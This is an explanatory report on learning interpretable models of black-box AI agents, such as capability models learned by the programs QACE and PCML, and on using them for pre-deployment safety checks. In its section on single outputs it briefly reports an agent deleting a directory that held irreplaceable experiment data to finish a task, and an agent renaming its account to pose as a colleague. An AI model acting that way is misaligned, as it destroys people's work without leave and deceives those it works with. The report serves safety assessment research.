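# Interpretable learned world models and pre-deployment safety checks on AI agents

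## Sequential decisions, black-box agents and the models that describe them

An AI agent is a system that pursues an objective by acting, observing what changed and acting again. Examples include robots that tidy a house and language-model agents that repair software or fill in web forms. Most run on neural networks with billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what the agent will do over a long run of steps. One proposal is to learn a second, far smaller model that describes the agent's world or behaviour in terms a person can follow. Engineers would then search this model for dangerous outcomes before deploying the agent. Whether this works depends on how closely the small model matches the agent and whether its vocabulary can express the harms that matter.

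### States, actions and policies

Sequential decision-making means choosing actions one after another, where each action changes the situation for the next choice. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Baier, Keane and colleagues break it into an agent, an environment and a task. One of the seminar's working groups added that the environment must have a state that can change. Under that condition, picking among slot machines counts if their odds change over time, but not if the odds are fixed.

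When a household robot cleans a hall, the state is the situation at one moment: where the robot is, how much charge its battery holds, whether it has the vacuum cleaner, and how dirty the floor is. An action is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward, gripping or docking at the charger. Its policy is the rule, learned or written, that it uses to pick an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through as it follows its policy. The same policy can produce different trajectories from the same start, because wheels slip and batteries drain at different rates.

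Sequential decisions are usually modelled as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward that scores how well things are going, and, for every state *s* and action *a*, a probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that the next state will be *s′*. For example, if the robot vacuums on a low battery, there might be a 0.9 probability that the floor ends up clean and a 0.1 probability that the battery dies and the floor stays dirty. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This assumption can fail if the state leaves out something relevant, such as the battery's age, because the robot's history then helps predict the next state. Real agents rarely see the full state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on world models,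 describes an agent that acts on its history of observations and past actions, which it uses to build an internal estimate of the current state.

### Why checking single outputs is not enough

Baier and colleagues point out that research on explaining AI has mostly dealt with single input-output mappings, such as why a network gave a particular label to an image. Checking an agent's outputs one at a time misses much of what can go wrong, partly because small error rates compound over a task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *t* steps succeed with probability *pᵗ*. An agent with a 99% success rate per step therefore completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, which means it fails about two such tasks in five.

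Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for task length. The success rate drops to *s* after roughly ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the step accuracy. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain too small to notice in single-step tests makes the feasible task ten times longer. They explicitly assume that step accuracy is constant and independent from one step to the next, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds in general. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat the formula only as a baseline, because an agent may recover from an error and because dependence between steps can push the true figure well above or below it.

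Sinha and colleagues tested how language models' step accuracy changes over time by giving them a task that required no problem-solving. The models had a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and in each turn they received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were near perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, which means that earlier errors make later ones more likely. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the inserted errors.

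Agents on realistic tasks show a similar pattern. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and human annotators marked where each run first went wrong. Once an agent had made a mistake, it solved the task only 30.5% of the time. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of that ratio may come from hard tasks, where errors would cluster anyway. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by planting the errors, but their task is artificial.

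An assessor also cannot measure reliability on short tasks and extrapolate to longer ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, give the example of a robot agent that moves a coloured cube reliably but fails completely once the task takes three moves in sequence. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open models, doubling the number of steps requested and scoring only the opening steps that the short and long versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the long version every time, and the longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on, and in 2026 concluded that the rate declines. Zhao explains that published success rates cannot settle this question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks,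 each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same overall curve as a declining rate.

Long runs can still succeed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a million steps by splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces, with error detection and voting at each one. The method only works for tasks that can be split this way.

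Success at a task does not rule out harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project, cleared the largest directory it could find and finished the job. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. Wang, Wen and colleagues retell a case from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. They trace the damage to the way the steps connect. To catch such cases in advance, an assessor needs a model that can predict whole trajectories, including ones that nobody has yet observed.

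### Three things called a model

The word "model" covers three different objects here, and confusing them leads people to expect answers that the object in hand cannot give.

A world model estimates P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that state *s′* follows when action *a* is taken in state *s*. A world model of the house can predict what would happen if the robot vacuumed the hall on a low battery, but not whether the robot would choose to do so.

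A model of the agent's policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. One example is a small decision tree that imitates a neural network. An assessor might learn from it that the robot starts vacuuming whenever the floor is dirty, whatever the battery reading. The policy model doesn't predict the effects of actions, so predicting a trajectory also requires a world model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues want to keep the policy and the world model separate even when one neural network does both jobs, because an unsafe action can come from a wrong prediction, a badly stated objective or poor planning, and each needs a different fix.

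A capability model predicts what happens when someone tells an agent to achieve a given objective, including failures and side effects. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* that users often need this kind of model. Whether a robot can clean the kitchen, for example, depends on how it plans, which a model of its elementary movements leaves out. They work with black-box agents, which an assessor can give tasks and observe but whose inner workings are unknown or unreadable. Formally, such an agent is a function that takes a starting state and an objective and returns a probability distribution over trajectories. The assessor does not know this distribution and can only sample from it by running the agent in a simulator.

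Capability models also have drawbacks. Bramblett and colleagues learn from data in which each entry records the state before an attempt, the capability attempted, and the state at the end. The data omit what happened in between, so they would not show that a robot knocked over a lamp on its way and set it upright again. A capability model also describes only one agent, so a software update to the robot may make it outdated even if a world model of the house is still accurate.

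### Predicates, conditions and effects

A model whose states are camera images is of little use to a human reader, so researchers usually describe states with predicates. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of objects in a state, such as charged(robot) or at(charger, robot). An abstraction function takes a raw state and returns the set of predicates that hold in it. A battery at 80% and a battery at 60% might both become charged(robot), and every position within the hall becomes at(hall, robot). In one of Bramblett and colleagues' test environments, a seven-by-seven grid, the abstraction keeps only which quadrant the agent is in and which quadrant the key is in. Five true-or-false facts allow at most 2⁵ = 32 abstract states, far fewer than the number of possible camera images.

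The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard notation for using predicates to describe what actions do. Each action has a condition, which must hold before the action applies, and effects, which list the facts that become true or false afterwards. Facts that the effects don't mention stay the same. A probabilistic variant lets one action have several possible outcomes, each with a probability.

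Bramblett and colleagues use this style of notation for capabilities, and illustrate it with a robot that has orders to clean a location, *l₁*:

```
Objective:  clean(l1)
Condition:  has(robot, vacuum) and
            (charged(robot) or at(charger, robot))
Effects:    0.50   clean(l1) and not charged(robot)
            0.25   clean(l1) and at(charger, robot)
            0.25   not charged(robot)
```

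The condition holds if the robot has the vacuum and is either charged or already at the charger. When it holds, half the time the room ends up clean and the battery flat. In a quarter of cases, the room ends up clean and the robot is at the charger. In the remaining quarter, the battery is flat and the room is as dirty as before. If the robot began at the charger with a flat battery, this last outcome changes nothing.

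The condition contains an "or" because an agent can reach the same range of outcomes from quite different starting points. One capability can have several such rules for different conditions, and this rule does not cover a robot without a vacuum. The example is a textbook illustration with invented numbers. This report later describes the algorithm that learns such rules from a real agent and the safety calculations they permit.

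### Sound and complete

A learned model is sound if every transition it predicts really occurs, and complete if it predicts every transition that really occurs. Suppose that the rule above is exactly true, and that the robot starts fully charged and with the vacuum, in a dirty room, away from the charger. Here are three candidate models of what may happen next.

| Outcome | Really occurs | Model A predicts it | Model B predicts it | Model C predicts it |
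|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room clean, battery flat | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Room clean, robot at charger | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Room dirty, battery flat | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Room clean, battery charged, robot away from charger | no | no | yes | no |
| **Sound?** | | yes | no | yes |
| **Complete?** | | no | yes | yes |

Bramblett and colleagues define soundness and completeness relative to a set of transitions. Requiring soundness with respect to the transitions observed so far would be too strict, because any model that generalises will predict transitions from untested states, and these are not yet in the data. They therefore require completeness with respect to the observed transitions, but soundness only with respect to all the transitions the agent could actually make, a set that nobody has for a real black-box agent.

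Soundness and completeness also ignore probabilities. A model with the right three outcomes but probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 instead of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 is still sound and complete, even though it understates the chance of a flat battery in a dirty room by more than half. Bramblett and colleagues measure such errors with the variational distance, the average difference between the transition probabilities of two models. Here the differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, so the distance is 0.10.

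The word "sound" will confuse readers from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. There, a method of analysis is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always right. Model A is sound in the table's sense but still produces a false assurance. It contains no outcome in which the room stays dirty, so it wrongly implies that the room always ends up clean. Model B gives the right answer to this question. Its invented fourth outcome can at worst cause a false alarm, for instance if someone asks whether the robot always ends up either flat or at the charger. A "safe" verdict is trustworthy only if the model leaves out no real outcome, a property Bramblett and colleagues call completeness.

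The requirement is reversed for claims that something is possible. Showing that the robot can finish away from the charger with a clean room and a charged battery requires a model without invented outcomes, so Model B would be misleading.

In stating their first theorem, Bramblett and colleagues call one of their two learned models "sound", but their proof shows that it is complete. Baier and colleagues record another usage, in which an explanation is sound if it is logically consistent with the planning system it explains. From here on, "sound" and "complete" describe models, as defined in the table, unless otherwise noted.

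### Interpretable models and pre-deployment checks

"Interpretable" is used loosely in AI research. To support a safety check, an interpretable model needs at least a stated vocabulary, so that a reader knows which facts the model can express, and rules that a person can read and question. The cleaning rule qualifies because a reader can ask why being at the charger should count as much as being charged, and then test it. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes the transparency of planning systems to their explicit actions, states and goals, and treats each proposed correction to a PDDL rule as feedback that the human modeller can interpret.

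Notation alone does not make a model understandable. A condition that lists four hundred separate states is valid PDDL, but no one will take it in. The planning researchers at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed a more demanding test of understanding, which is whether users can apply what they have learned to a new situation and identify when the approach might fail. A model that passes this test can still be false, though legibility makes errors easier to find if someone checks for them.

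A pre-deployment check is a test or proof that must succeed before a system goes into use. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. An example is "When told to clean the hall with a charged battery, the robot ends up with a flat battery and away from the charger in at most one run in a hundred." A statement like "The robot should be careful with its battery" is too vague to be a specification. The check may run the agent many times and count how often it violates the specification. With an explicit model, the check may instead be model checking, in which an algorithm examines every behaviour the model allows and decides whether the stated property holds, or how probable it is.

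Wang, Zhang and colleagues set two conditions for accepting evidence from models used as evaluators. The model must be sufficiently independent of the system being evaluated, and the simulated situations must cover those in which the system will operate. They add that a formal guarantee holds only under its assumptions about states, dynamics and disturbances. When the check runs on a learned model, one of those assumptions is that the model is accurate.

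## Learning what an agent can do by setting it tasks

A black-box agent doesn't come with an accurate model, so someone has to learn one. Siddharth Srivastava, Pulkit Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University have spent several years developing programs that learn such a model by setting the agent tasks in a simulator and recording what happens. Their first program could describe simple planners whose actions always had the same result. The latest, PCML, describes robots and game players that run on language models.

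### Why a list of actions is not enough

Someone who hires a delivery worker can ask whether he would put refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and worry if he says yes in summer. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, point out that the owner of a delivery robot has a harder time finding out what it would do, because the owner did not design it, may have no access to its software, and can't assume that it still behaves as it did when it left the factory.

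In their 2025 tutorial *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, Srivastava and Verma distinguish an agent's functionality, the low-level actions open to it, from its capabilities, what its planning and learning algorithms can do with those actions. In their example, a game in the style of *The Legend of Zelda*, the hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The functionality consists of five keystrokes. An agent that always defeats Ganon has the same five keystrokes as one that always blunders into him and loses, so a model of the keystrokes can't distinguish them. It also can't show what else an agent does on the way to its objective, because that depends on the route the agent chooses.

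Announcing the tutorial at its conference, AAAI (2025) contrasts AI agents with ordinary machines, which are safe partly because they can do so little. An agent that takes open-ended instructions and adapts to its surroundings lacks that protection. Its makers can't try every instruction in every home before they sell it, so some of the assessment has to happen later, on behalf of people who aren't engineers. In his dissertation, *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems*, Verma says he took up the problem because a layperson can't easily use such systems without unintended side effects.

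Srivastava and Verma also list four places where things can go wrong between a user's wish and the result. The user may specify the wrong thing, the agent's internal objective may differ from the specification, its behaviour may differ from its objective, and the real outcome may differ from what it computed. Someone who looks inside the agent has to examine each of these, whereas giving the agent an instruction and recording the result shows their combined effect, provided the simulator is accurate.

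The method requires only that the agent accept instructions and run in a simulator, which most developers already have for their own testing. Developers can keep their software secret, and a regulator could apply the same procedure to agents with very different designs. The simulator is the weak point, because programming errors in it will carry over into the learned model. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava acknowledge this and leave the verification of simulators to other research.

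### Questions about plans

The 2019 program, the agent interrogation algorithm, learns a model of an agent's actions. This is less than the argument above requires, but the later programs build on how it chooses questions. The algorithm writes its models in the style of STRIPS, a forerunner of PDDL in which a condition is a list of facts joined by "and" and each action has exactly one outcome.

Even in this simple notation, there are far too many possible models to test one by one. An action's condition can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. The action's effect can make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations for each pair of a predicate and an action, so 32 such pairs allow 9³² ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁰ models. Verma and colleagues exclude two of the nine combinations as redundant, because an action that requires a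 predicate to be true doesn't need to make it true, and the same goes for false. The remaining seven still allow 7³² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ models.

The algorithm avoids this search by settling one slot at a time. A slot is the role of one predicate in the condition or effect of one action. The algorithm makes three versions of its partial model, one for each possible role, and compares them in pairs. For each pair, a standard planning program looks for a starting state and a sequence of actions for which the two versions predict different results. The agent then runs that sequence in the simulator, and the algorithm records how many steps the agent completed and what state it reached. If a version's prediction is wrong, the algorithm drops that version and every complete model that could have been built from it. Otherwise, that version would have become three models after the next slot and nine after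 the slot after that.

Suppose an agent can load a package only when the truck and the package are at the same depot, and loading moves the package from the depot into the truck. One candidate model omits that the package leaves the depot. The algorithm has the agent load a package and checks the final state. The candidate wrongly predicts that the package is both in the truck and still at the depot, so the algorithm drops it.

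Failed attempts are harder to interpret. If the package was in another city, the agent's failure to load it doesn't help choose between two candidates that differ only on what loading does. The algorithm then looks for a state in which loading works and varies the facts one by one to find which ones loading requires.

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten domains from the International Planning Competition. They gave each agent the competition's model and hid it from the algorithm, which needed from 17 queries for the smallest domain to 535 for the largest. Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, took 48 queries, although its 36 pairs of predicates and actions allow about 2.7 × 10³⁰ possible models. The researchers also compared the algorithm with FAMA, a program that learns from whatever runs it is given, in this case random ones. FAMA sometimes came close to the right model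 sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as it learned, so a user wouldn't know when to stop adding runs.

In two further tests, the agent reported its state as an image, and the researchers wrote classifiers to extract the predicates. The algorithm found the right model both times, but it needed 252 queries for one of the domains, Doors, which has only 40 slots. None of the ten competition domains took more queries than it had slots.

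The researchers prove that the algorithm always stops and returns only models equivalent to the agent's own. The proof assumes that the agent has a model in this notation and that its actions are deterministic. Both assumptions were true of the test agents because each ran on a PDDL model. The tests therefore show that the search is efficient, but they can't show how well STRIPS-style rules describe an agent built some other way.

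### Queries as experiments

Even plentiful records of an agent in use can leave out situations that would show what it can do, so it helps to set the agent tasks. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a delivery robot that has only ever encountered blue crates. A program that learns from its records may conclude that the robot can deliver only blue crates, but if the program can test the robot with a red crate, it will find out that colour makes no difference.

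In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. The interrogation algorithm intervenes in two ways. It chooses the starting state to learn what an action requires, and it chooses which actions the agent carries out to learn what they do. Verma and Srivastava map the parts of a STRIPS-style model onto a standard definition of a causal model, and show that the learned model contains the same causal relationships as the agent's true model. The result depends on the 2019 proof and its assumptions, and also requires a simulator that can produce a red crate.

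Some programs that learn from records try to avoid the blue-crate error by deleting from the conditions any fact that no action ever changes. Verma and Srivastava show that this fails when some action can change the irrelevant fact. If all the places a truck leaves from are blue, and the domain includes an action that repaints them, the program keeps the spurious colour condition. Real conditions can also be missing from records. If a truck has only driven within one city, the records don't show whether it can drive to another.

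The paper also considers a more informative type of query, in which the agent reports which condition was missing when an action failed. Two such queries per action would be enough, but the agent would have to know the conditions for its own actions. An agent that doesn't know them would have to try the action in every state to find out. The original queries suit black-box agents better because they only require the agent to run a short plan.

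### Capabilities that nobody listed

Both of these papers assume that the assessor has a list of the agent's actions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) describes a program that works without this list and learns the agent's capabilities from its behaviour. It is the first of these programs to address the argument about Link and his five keystrokes.

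The program gives the agent random tasks and records every state the agent passes through, down to the pixels. It translates each state into the user's predicates and removes repetitions, because many keystrokes change nothing that the predicates can express. Each remaining step from one abstract state to the next is a candidate capability. In one step, for instance, Ganon is alive and next to Link, and then he is dead and his cell is empty. The program replaces the specific cells and characters with variables and merges candidates that are then identical.

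At this stage, a candidate lists the changes seen in a few recorded runs, and the program must still find out which of the surrounding facts were necessary. It uses the 2019 method to choose a question, but the agent can't carry out a capability such as "defeat Ganon" by name. The program therefore converts the question into a series of waypoints and tests whether the agent can get from each to the next by its own methods. To test whether Ganon has to be alive, it sets up one state with a live Ganon beside Link and a second state without Ganon. If the agent gets from the first state to the second, the program discards the version of the candidate that requires Ganon to be dead already.

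Verma and colleagues prove that the resulting descriptions agree with all recorded runs, that the agent really can do what they describe, and that with unlimited random runs the program will discover every capability the vocabulary can express. The proofs require a deterministic, fully visible environment and local connectivity, which means that the agent can move between any two detailed states that share the same abstract description. In the games, the predicates leave out which way Link is facing, although some keystrokes work only in one direction. Local connectivity still holds as long as Link can turn round. A one-way drop in the middle of a room would break it if the predicates recorded only which room Link is in.

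The researchers tested the program on four games, with agents that searched for a solution and agents that followed hand-written policies. The policy agents needed more queries in almost every case because the waypoints often lay off the policy's route. An agent that fails to reach a waypoint may be unable to get there or may simply never go that way, and a "no" doesn't distinguish the two. In the accompanying user study, covered in a later section, people predicted the agent's behaviour better from capability descriptions than from keystrokes.

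### Actions with uncertain outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the queries to agents for which the same instruction can have different results. Its running example is a café robot. When the robot is told to pick up an item and the conditions are right, it ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, runs out of charge with probability 0.2, and does nothing with probability 0.1.

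A fixed sequence of instructions is a poor test for such a robot, because the second instruction may make no sense if the first one failed. The new queries are therefore small policies. One of them has the robot pick up an item if its arm is empty, drive to the dishwasher if it is holding something, and put the item down once it gets there. Each query also includes a starting state, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of repetitions (five in the experiments). The program, QACE, first works out the conditions and the possible outcomes, then estimates the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurred.

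Two theorems have been proved about QACE. The first is that the learned model is sound and complete if the assessor's predicates are the same ones that the agent's true model uses. The second is that the learned probabilities also converge to the correct values as the number of repetitions goes to infinity, as long as each outcome can be distinguished from the others in at least one state. For example, "the room becomes clean" and "nothing happens" look the same in a room that is already clean.

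Verma and colleagues trained QACE on problems with at most seven objects and tested the learned models on larger ones. They compared it with GLIB, a program that explores by setting the agent distant goals, on four simulated agents. QACE converged faster on three of them, and needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB used to reach its best accuracy. GLIB did slightly better on a warehouse robot with only two capabilities. QACE also learned an accurate model of the café robot, whose simulator tracks continuous positions and angles. GLIB wasn't compatible with that robot's software, so the two couldn't be compared on it.

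QACE again requires a list of the agent's capabilities, which the discovery program did not need. Its conditions can also combine terms only with "and".

### How PCML works

In December 2025, Bramblett and colleagues published Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), which combines these lines of work. It needs no list of capabilities, allows several outcomes, and does not restrict the form of a condition. Its inputs are the agent, an abstraction function, and a simulator that can return to any earlier state.

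PCML begins with a random walk in the simulator. Whenever a predicate changes from one state to the next, that change becomes a candidate intent, meaning a short-term objective that the agent might be able to achieve. If the walk takes the robot into the kitchen, being in the hall and being in the bedroom become candidates too, because they are facts of the same type. Intents can combine several facts, but in the experiments each was a single fact. PCML repeats this step whenever it collects new data, so it can add capabilities that the random walk missed.

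To test a capability *c*, PCML gives the agent the intent and lets it try. It stores the abstract state before the attempt, *s*, and after it, *s′*. The effect of the attempt consists of the facts that became true, *s′* \ *s*, and the facts that became false, *s* \ *s′*. PCML repeats the attempt several times from the same state to collect a set of effects, then groups the states that have the same set. Each group becomes one rule of the capability model. The rule's outcomes are these effects, with probabilities estimated from how often each one occurred.

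The rule also needs a condition, and here PCML has to decide what to do about states it has never tested. It keeps two answers. Let ℓ(*s*) be the complete description of a state, which lists every fact that is true in it and the negation of every fact that is false. For a group *G*, the two conditions are:

```
Pessimistic:  pcond(G) = OR of ℓ(s), over every state s in G
Optimistic:   ocond(G) = NOT [ OR of ℓ(s), over every state s
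                               in the other groups ]
```

The pessimistic condition accepts only states in which the agent has already shown these effects. The optimistic condition accepts every state except those in which the agent has shown a different set of effects. Using only pessimistic conditions gives a pessimistic model, and using only optimistic conditions gives an optimistic model. The two models agree on every state that PCML has tested, so they disagree only where PCML lacks data.

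PCML next looks for a policy, built from the capabilities found so far, that leads the agent to a point of disagreement. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search simulates many sequences of capabilities and spends more of its effort on those that have looked promising. In state *s* it picks the capability *c* with the highest value of

```
Q(s, c) + κ √( ln N(s) / N(s, c) )
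```

where Q(*s*, *c*) estimates how much disagreement lies down that path, N(*s*) counts visits to the state, N(*s*, *c*) counts how often the search has tried *c* there, and κ sets how much weight rarely tried options get. Bramblett and colleagues set κ to √2 and ran 1,000 iterations per search.

The method has two versions. PCML-E computes the exact probability of every abstract state under each model, and measures disagreement by how much the two distributions differ. PCML-S follows one sampled state at a time, and scores a point when it reaches a state that one model allows and the other rules out. If the agent ends up in such a state, the model that ruled it out is wrong, so there is no need to search beyond it.

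The agent then carries out the policy 25 times. PCML adds the results to its data and rebuilds both models. It then chooses a new starting state, usually one of the states where the last query ended, favoring states it has tested less. It stops when its time runs out or when 20 queries in a row have produced nothing new, and returns the pessimistic model.

### One round in detail

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three predicates describe a cleaning robot's situation: whether the hall is clean, whether the battery is charged, and whether the hall light is on. PCML only learns rules for objectives that the agent hasn't yet achieved, so the hall starts out dirty, which leaves four states.

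PCML has tested two of the states with 25 attempts each. With a charged battery and the light off, the robot cleaned the hall and drained its battery 20 times, and drained its battery without finishing 5 times. With a low battery and the light off, nothing happened. The two states have different sets of effects, so PCML puts each in its own group. Earlier attempts also showed that the robot can always switch on the light.

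| Starting state (hall dirty) | Results so far | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, light off | clean and drained, or only drained | the same | the same |
| Low, light off | nothing | the same | the same |
| Charged, light on | untested | no rule applies | either group's effects are possible |
| Low, light on | untested | no rule applies | either group's effects are possible |

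The search finds a policy of switching on the light and then cleaning the hall. Both models predict that the first step leads to "charged, light on". Their predictions differ for the second step because no rule applies in the pessimistic model, so the state stays the same.

The robot runs the policy 25 times. It cleans the hall in 19 runs and only drains its battery in the other 6. These are the same effects as with the light off, so PCML puts the two charged states in one group. Its pessimistic condition is now "(dirty and charged and light off) or (dirty and charged and light on)", which simplifies to "dirty and charged". This removes the light from the condition, much as colour was removed for the crates. The estimated probability of a clean hall is (20 + 19) / 50 = 0.78.

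The two models still differ on "low, light on". Six of the runs ended in that state, so PCML may well start its next query there. If the robot does nothing, that state is grouped with the other low-battery state, and the models no longer differ on cleaning the hall.

### What the theorems establish

Bramblett and colleagues prove five theorems. Theorem 1 establishes that, with respect to the observed transitions, both models are complete at every stage (they omit nothing PCML has seen) and the pessimistic model is also sound (it predicts nothing beyond what PCML has seen).

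The model that PCML returns is "pessimistic" about which states its rules cover, not about how much harm could occur. Like Model A in the previous section, it can leave out real outcomes, so a safety check that relies on it can give false assurance. A user can reduce this danger by treating every state without a rule as unknown instead of assuming that nothing happens there.

The other theorems assume that the predicates and objects can express the agent's true capability model. Theorem 2 shows that some finite set of further transitions would then make the two models agree, meaning that both allow the same transitions, whatever the probabilities. The set is finite because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many transitions. Theorem 3 shows that once PCML has sampled every possible effect of every capability in every state, two models that agree are also correct. Theorem 4 covers the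 probabilities and shows that the variational distance from the true model goes to zero as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Users would most like to rely on Theorem 5, because it makes agreement between the two models a sign that they are correct. Its proof assumes that PCML has seen every possible transition, but its statement omits this requirement. A later section discusses what this means for rare outcomes.

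### Tests on language-model agents and others

Bramblett and colleagues tested PCML on several agents, three of which are much closer to current systems than the planners of 2019. In MiniGrid, the small grid from the previous section, GPT-4.1-mini faces lava, two locked doors and a key to one of them. In SayCan, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct controls a simulated robot arm that handles four blocks and a cup, picking each skill from a list of descriptions. In Overcooked, an agent trained by reinforcement learning prepares dishes in a kitchen. Other tests used LAO*, a classical planning algorithm, and a version of Blocksworld in which the vision-language model Phi-4 looks at a picture of the blocks and picks a move.

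The baseline was identical to PCML except that it used random sequences of 30 capabilities instead of PCML's search, so the comparison isolates the value of choosing queries well. The researchers didn't have the agents' true models to compare against, so they ran a thousand further episodes of 10 to 30 capabilities each. They then calculated the variational distance between the frequencies they observed and those the learned model produced on the same sequences.

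| Environment | Agent | Runs | Time limit | Compared with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | GPT-4.1-mini | 5 | 12 hours | PCML-S: distance about 60% lower |
| SayCan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 | 2 days | PCML-S: distance about 20% lower |
| Overcooked | reinforcement learning | 5 | 3 hours | PCML-E: distance 60% lower |
| Blocksworld | LAO* | 10 | 2 days | random needed 19 times as many attempts to match PCML |
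| Rendered Blocksworld | Phi-4 | 10 | 2 days | early lead, then a plateau |

Choosing queries carefully helped most where important states were hard to reach. In First Responders, an emergency-response domain, some transitions occur only after a particular sequence of capabilities. PCML found those sequences consistently, but random queries did not. Careful choice helped less with erratic agents such as the SayCan robot, whose behaviour varied so much that a well-planned query often didn't take it to the intended state.

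These percentages are relative to the baseline, so they don't show whether a model is accurate enough to base a decision on. Before calculating the distance, the researchers removed every rule under which the agent fails to achieve its objective, and every capability they had never seen it achieve. This makes sense for a user who wants to know what the agent is good for, but it means the scores don't reflect how well PCML predicts a situation in which the agent does damage and never succeeds.

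The contents of the learned models are better evidence for the approach. When told to go to the north-west part of the grid, the GPT-4.1-mini agent got there 10% of the time, and it tended to pick up a key it didn't need and open a door that wasn't in its way. It fetched the blue key 80% of the time when it started from the north-west, but failed when it started close to the key. The SayCan robot put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts, and in 40% it picked up the whole tower instead. Bramblett and colleagues trace some of the failures to the robot's object detector, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. Neither the rules of the grid nor a model of the robot's individual skills would have revealed much of this.

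The failure near the key also shows why PCML learns a separate rule for each object and place. An earlier version generalised across objects and places and predicted poorly, a problem covered in the later section on vocabulary.

GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were small models even in 2025, and they failed often enough that 25 repetitions were enough to learn a lot about them. A stronger agent will fail less often, so finding its remaining failures will take more attempts.

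### Related work from 2026

Newer agents still fail in ways that a capability model could record. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave language-model agents tasks in plain English, each described by a hidden PDDL model. Most failed episodes ended because the agent attempted an action whose precondition didn't hold. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and adding a memory for reflection or a second model as critic didn't improve on ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The hidden models describe the tasks and not the agents, so the paper tests planning and doesn't produce a capability model. Its results do support the emphasis of Srivastava's group on learning the conditions under which an agent succeeds.

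*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) also chooses its tests according to what the current model gets wrong. A generator proposes experiments based on recent failures, dead ends and wrong predictions. Each experiment restores a saved state, carries out a chosen series of actions in the real environment, and compares the result with the model's prediction. The model's score is the share of experiments in which the two match within a set tolerance. PCML searches for disagreement between two models, which can lead it to states it has never visited and where it therefore has no past errors. A generator guided by past errors is less likely to propose tests in such states, although this one also takes into account which parts of the model are uncertain.

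*ATLAS* (2026) uses recorded runs instead of setting tasks. It condenses runs of HackingBuddyGPT, a language-model agent that looks for security holes in computers, into a Markov chain, which is a diagram of abstract steps with the probability of moving from each to the next. The diagram shows, for example, that the agent usually begins by finding out which user it is and what privileges it has. A capability model leaves out this information about the agent's strategy. Because the method relies on recorded runs, Verma and Srivastava's warning about blue crates applies to it. The diagram may make a behavior look like a fixed habit when the agent did it only because all the test machines were alike.

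## Extracting a small program or automaton and verifying it

PCML and its predecessors predict what will happen when someone gives an agent an objective. Such models can't replace the agent because they don't choose actions, but a model of the agent's policy can. If a small decision tree picks nearly the same actions as a neural network, engineers can prove that the tree meets a specification and then deploy it in place of the network. Differences between the two may reduce performance, but they don't weaken the proof, which applies to the tree that is deployed.

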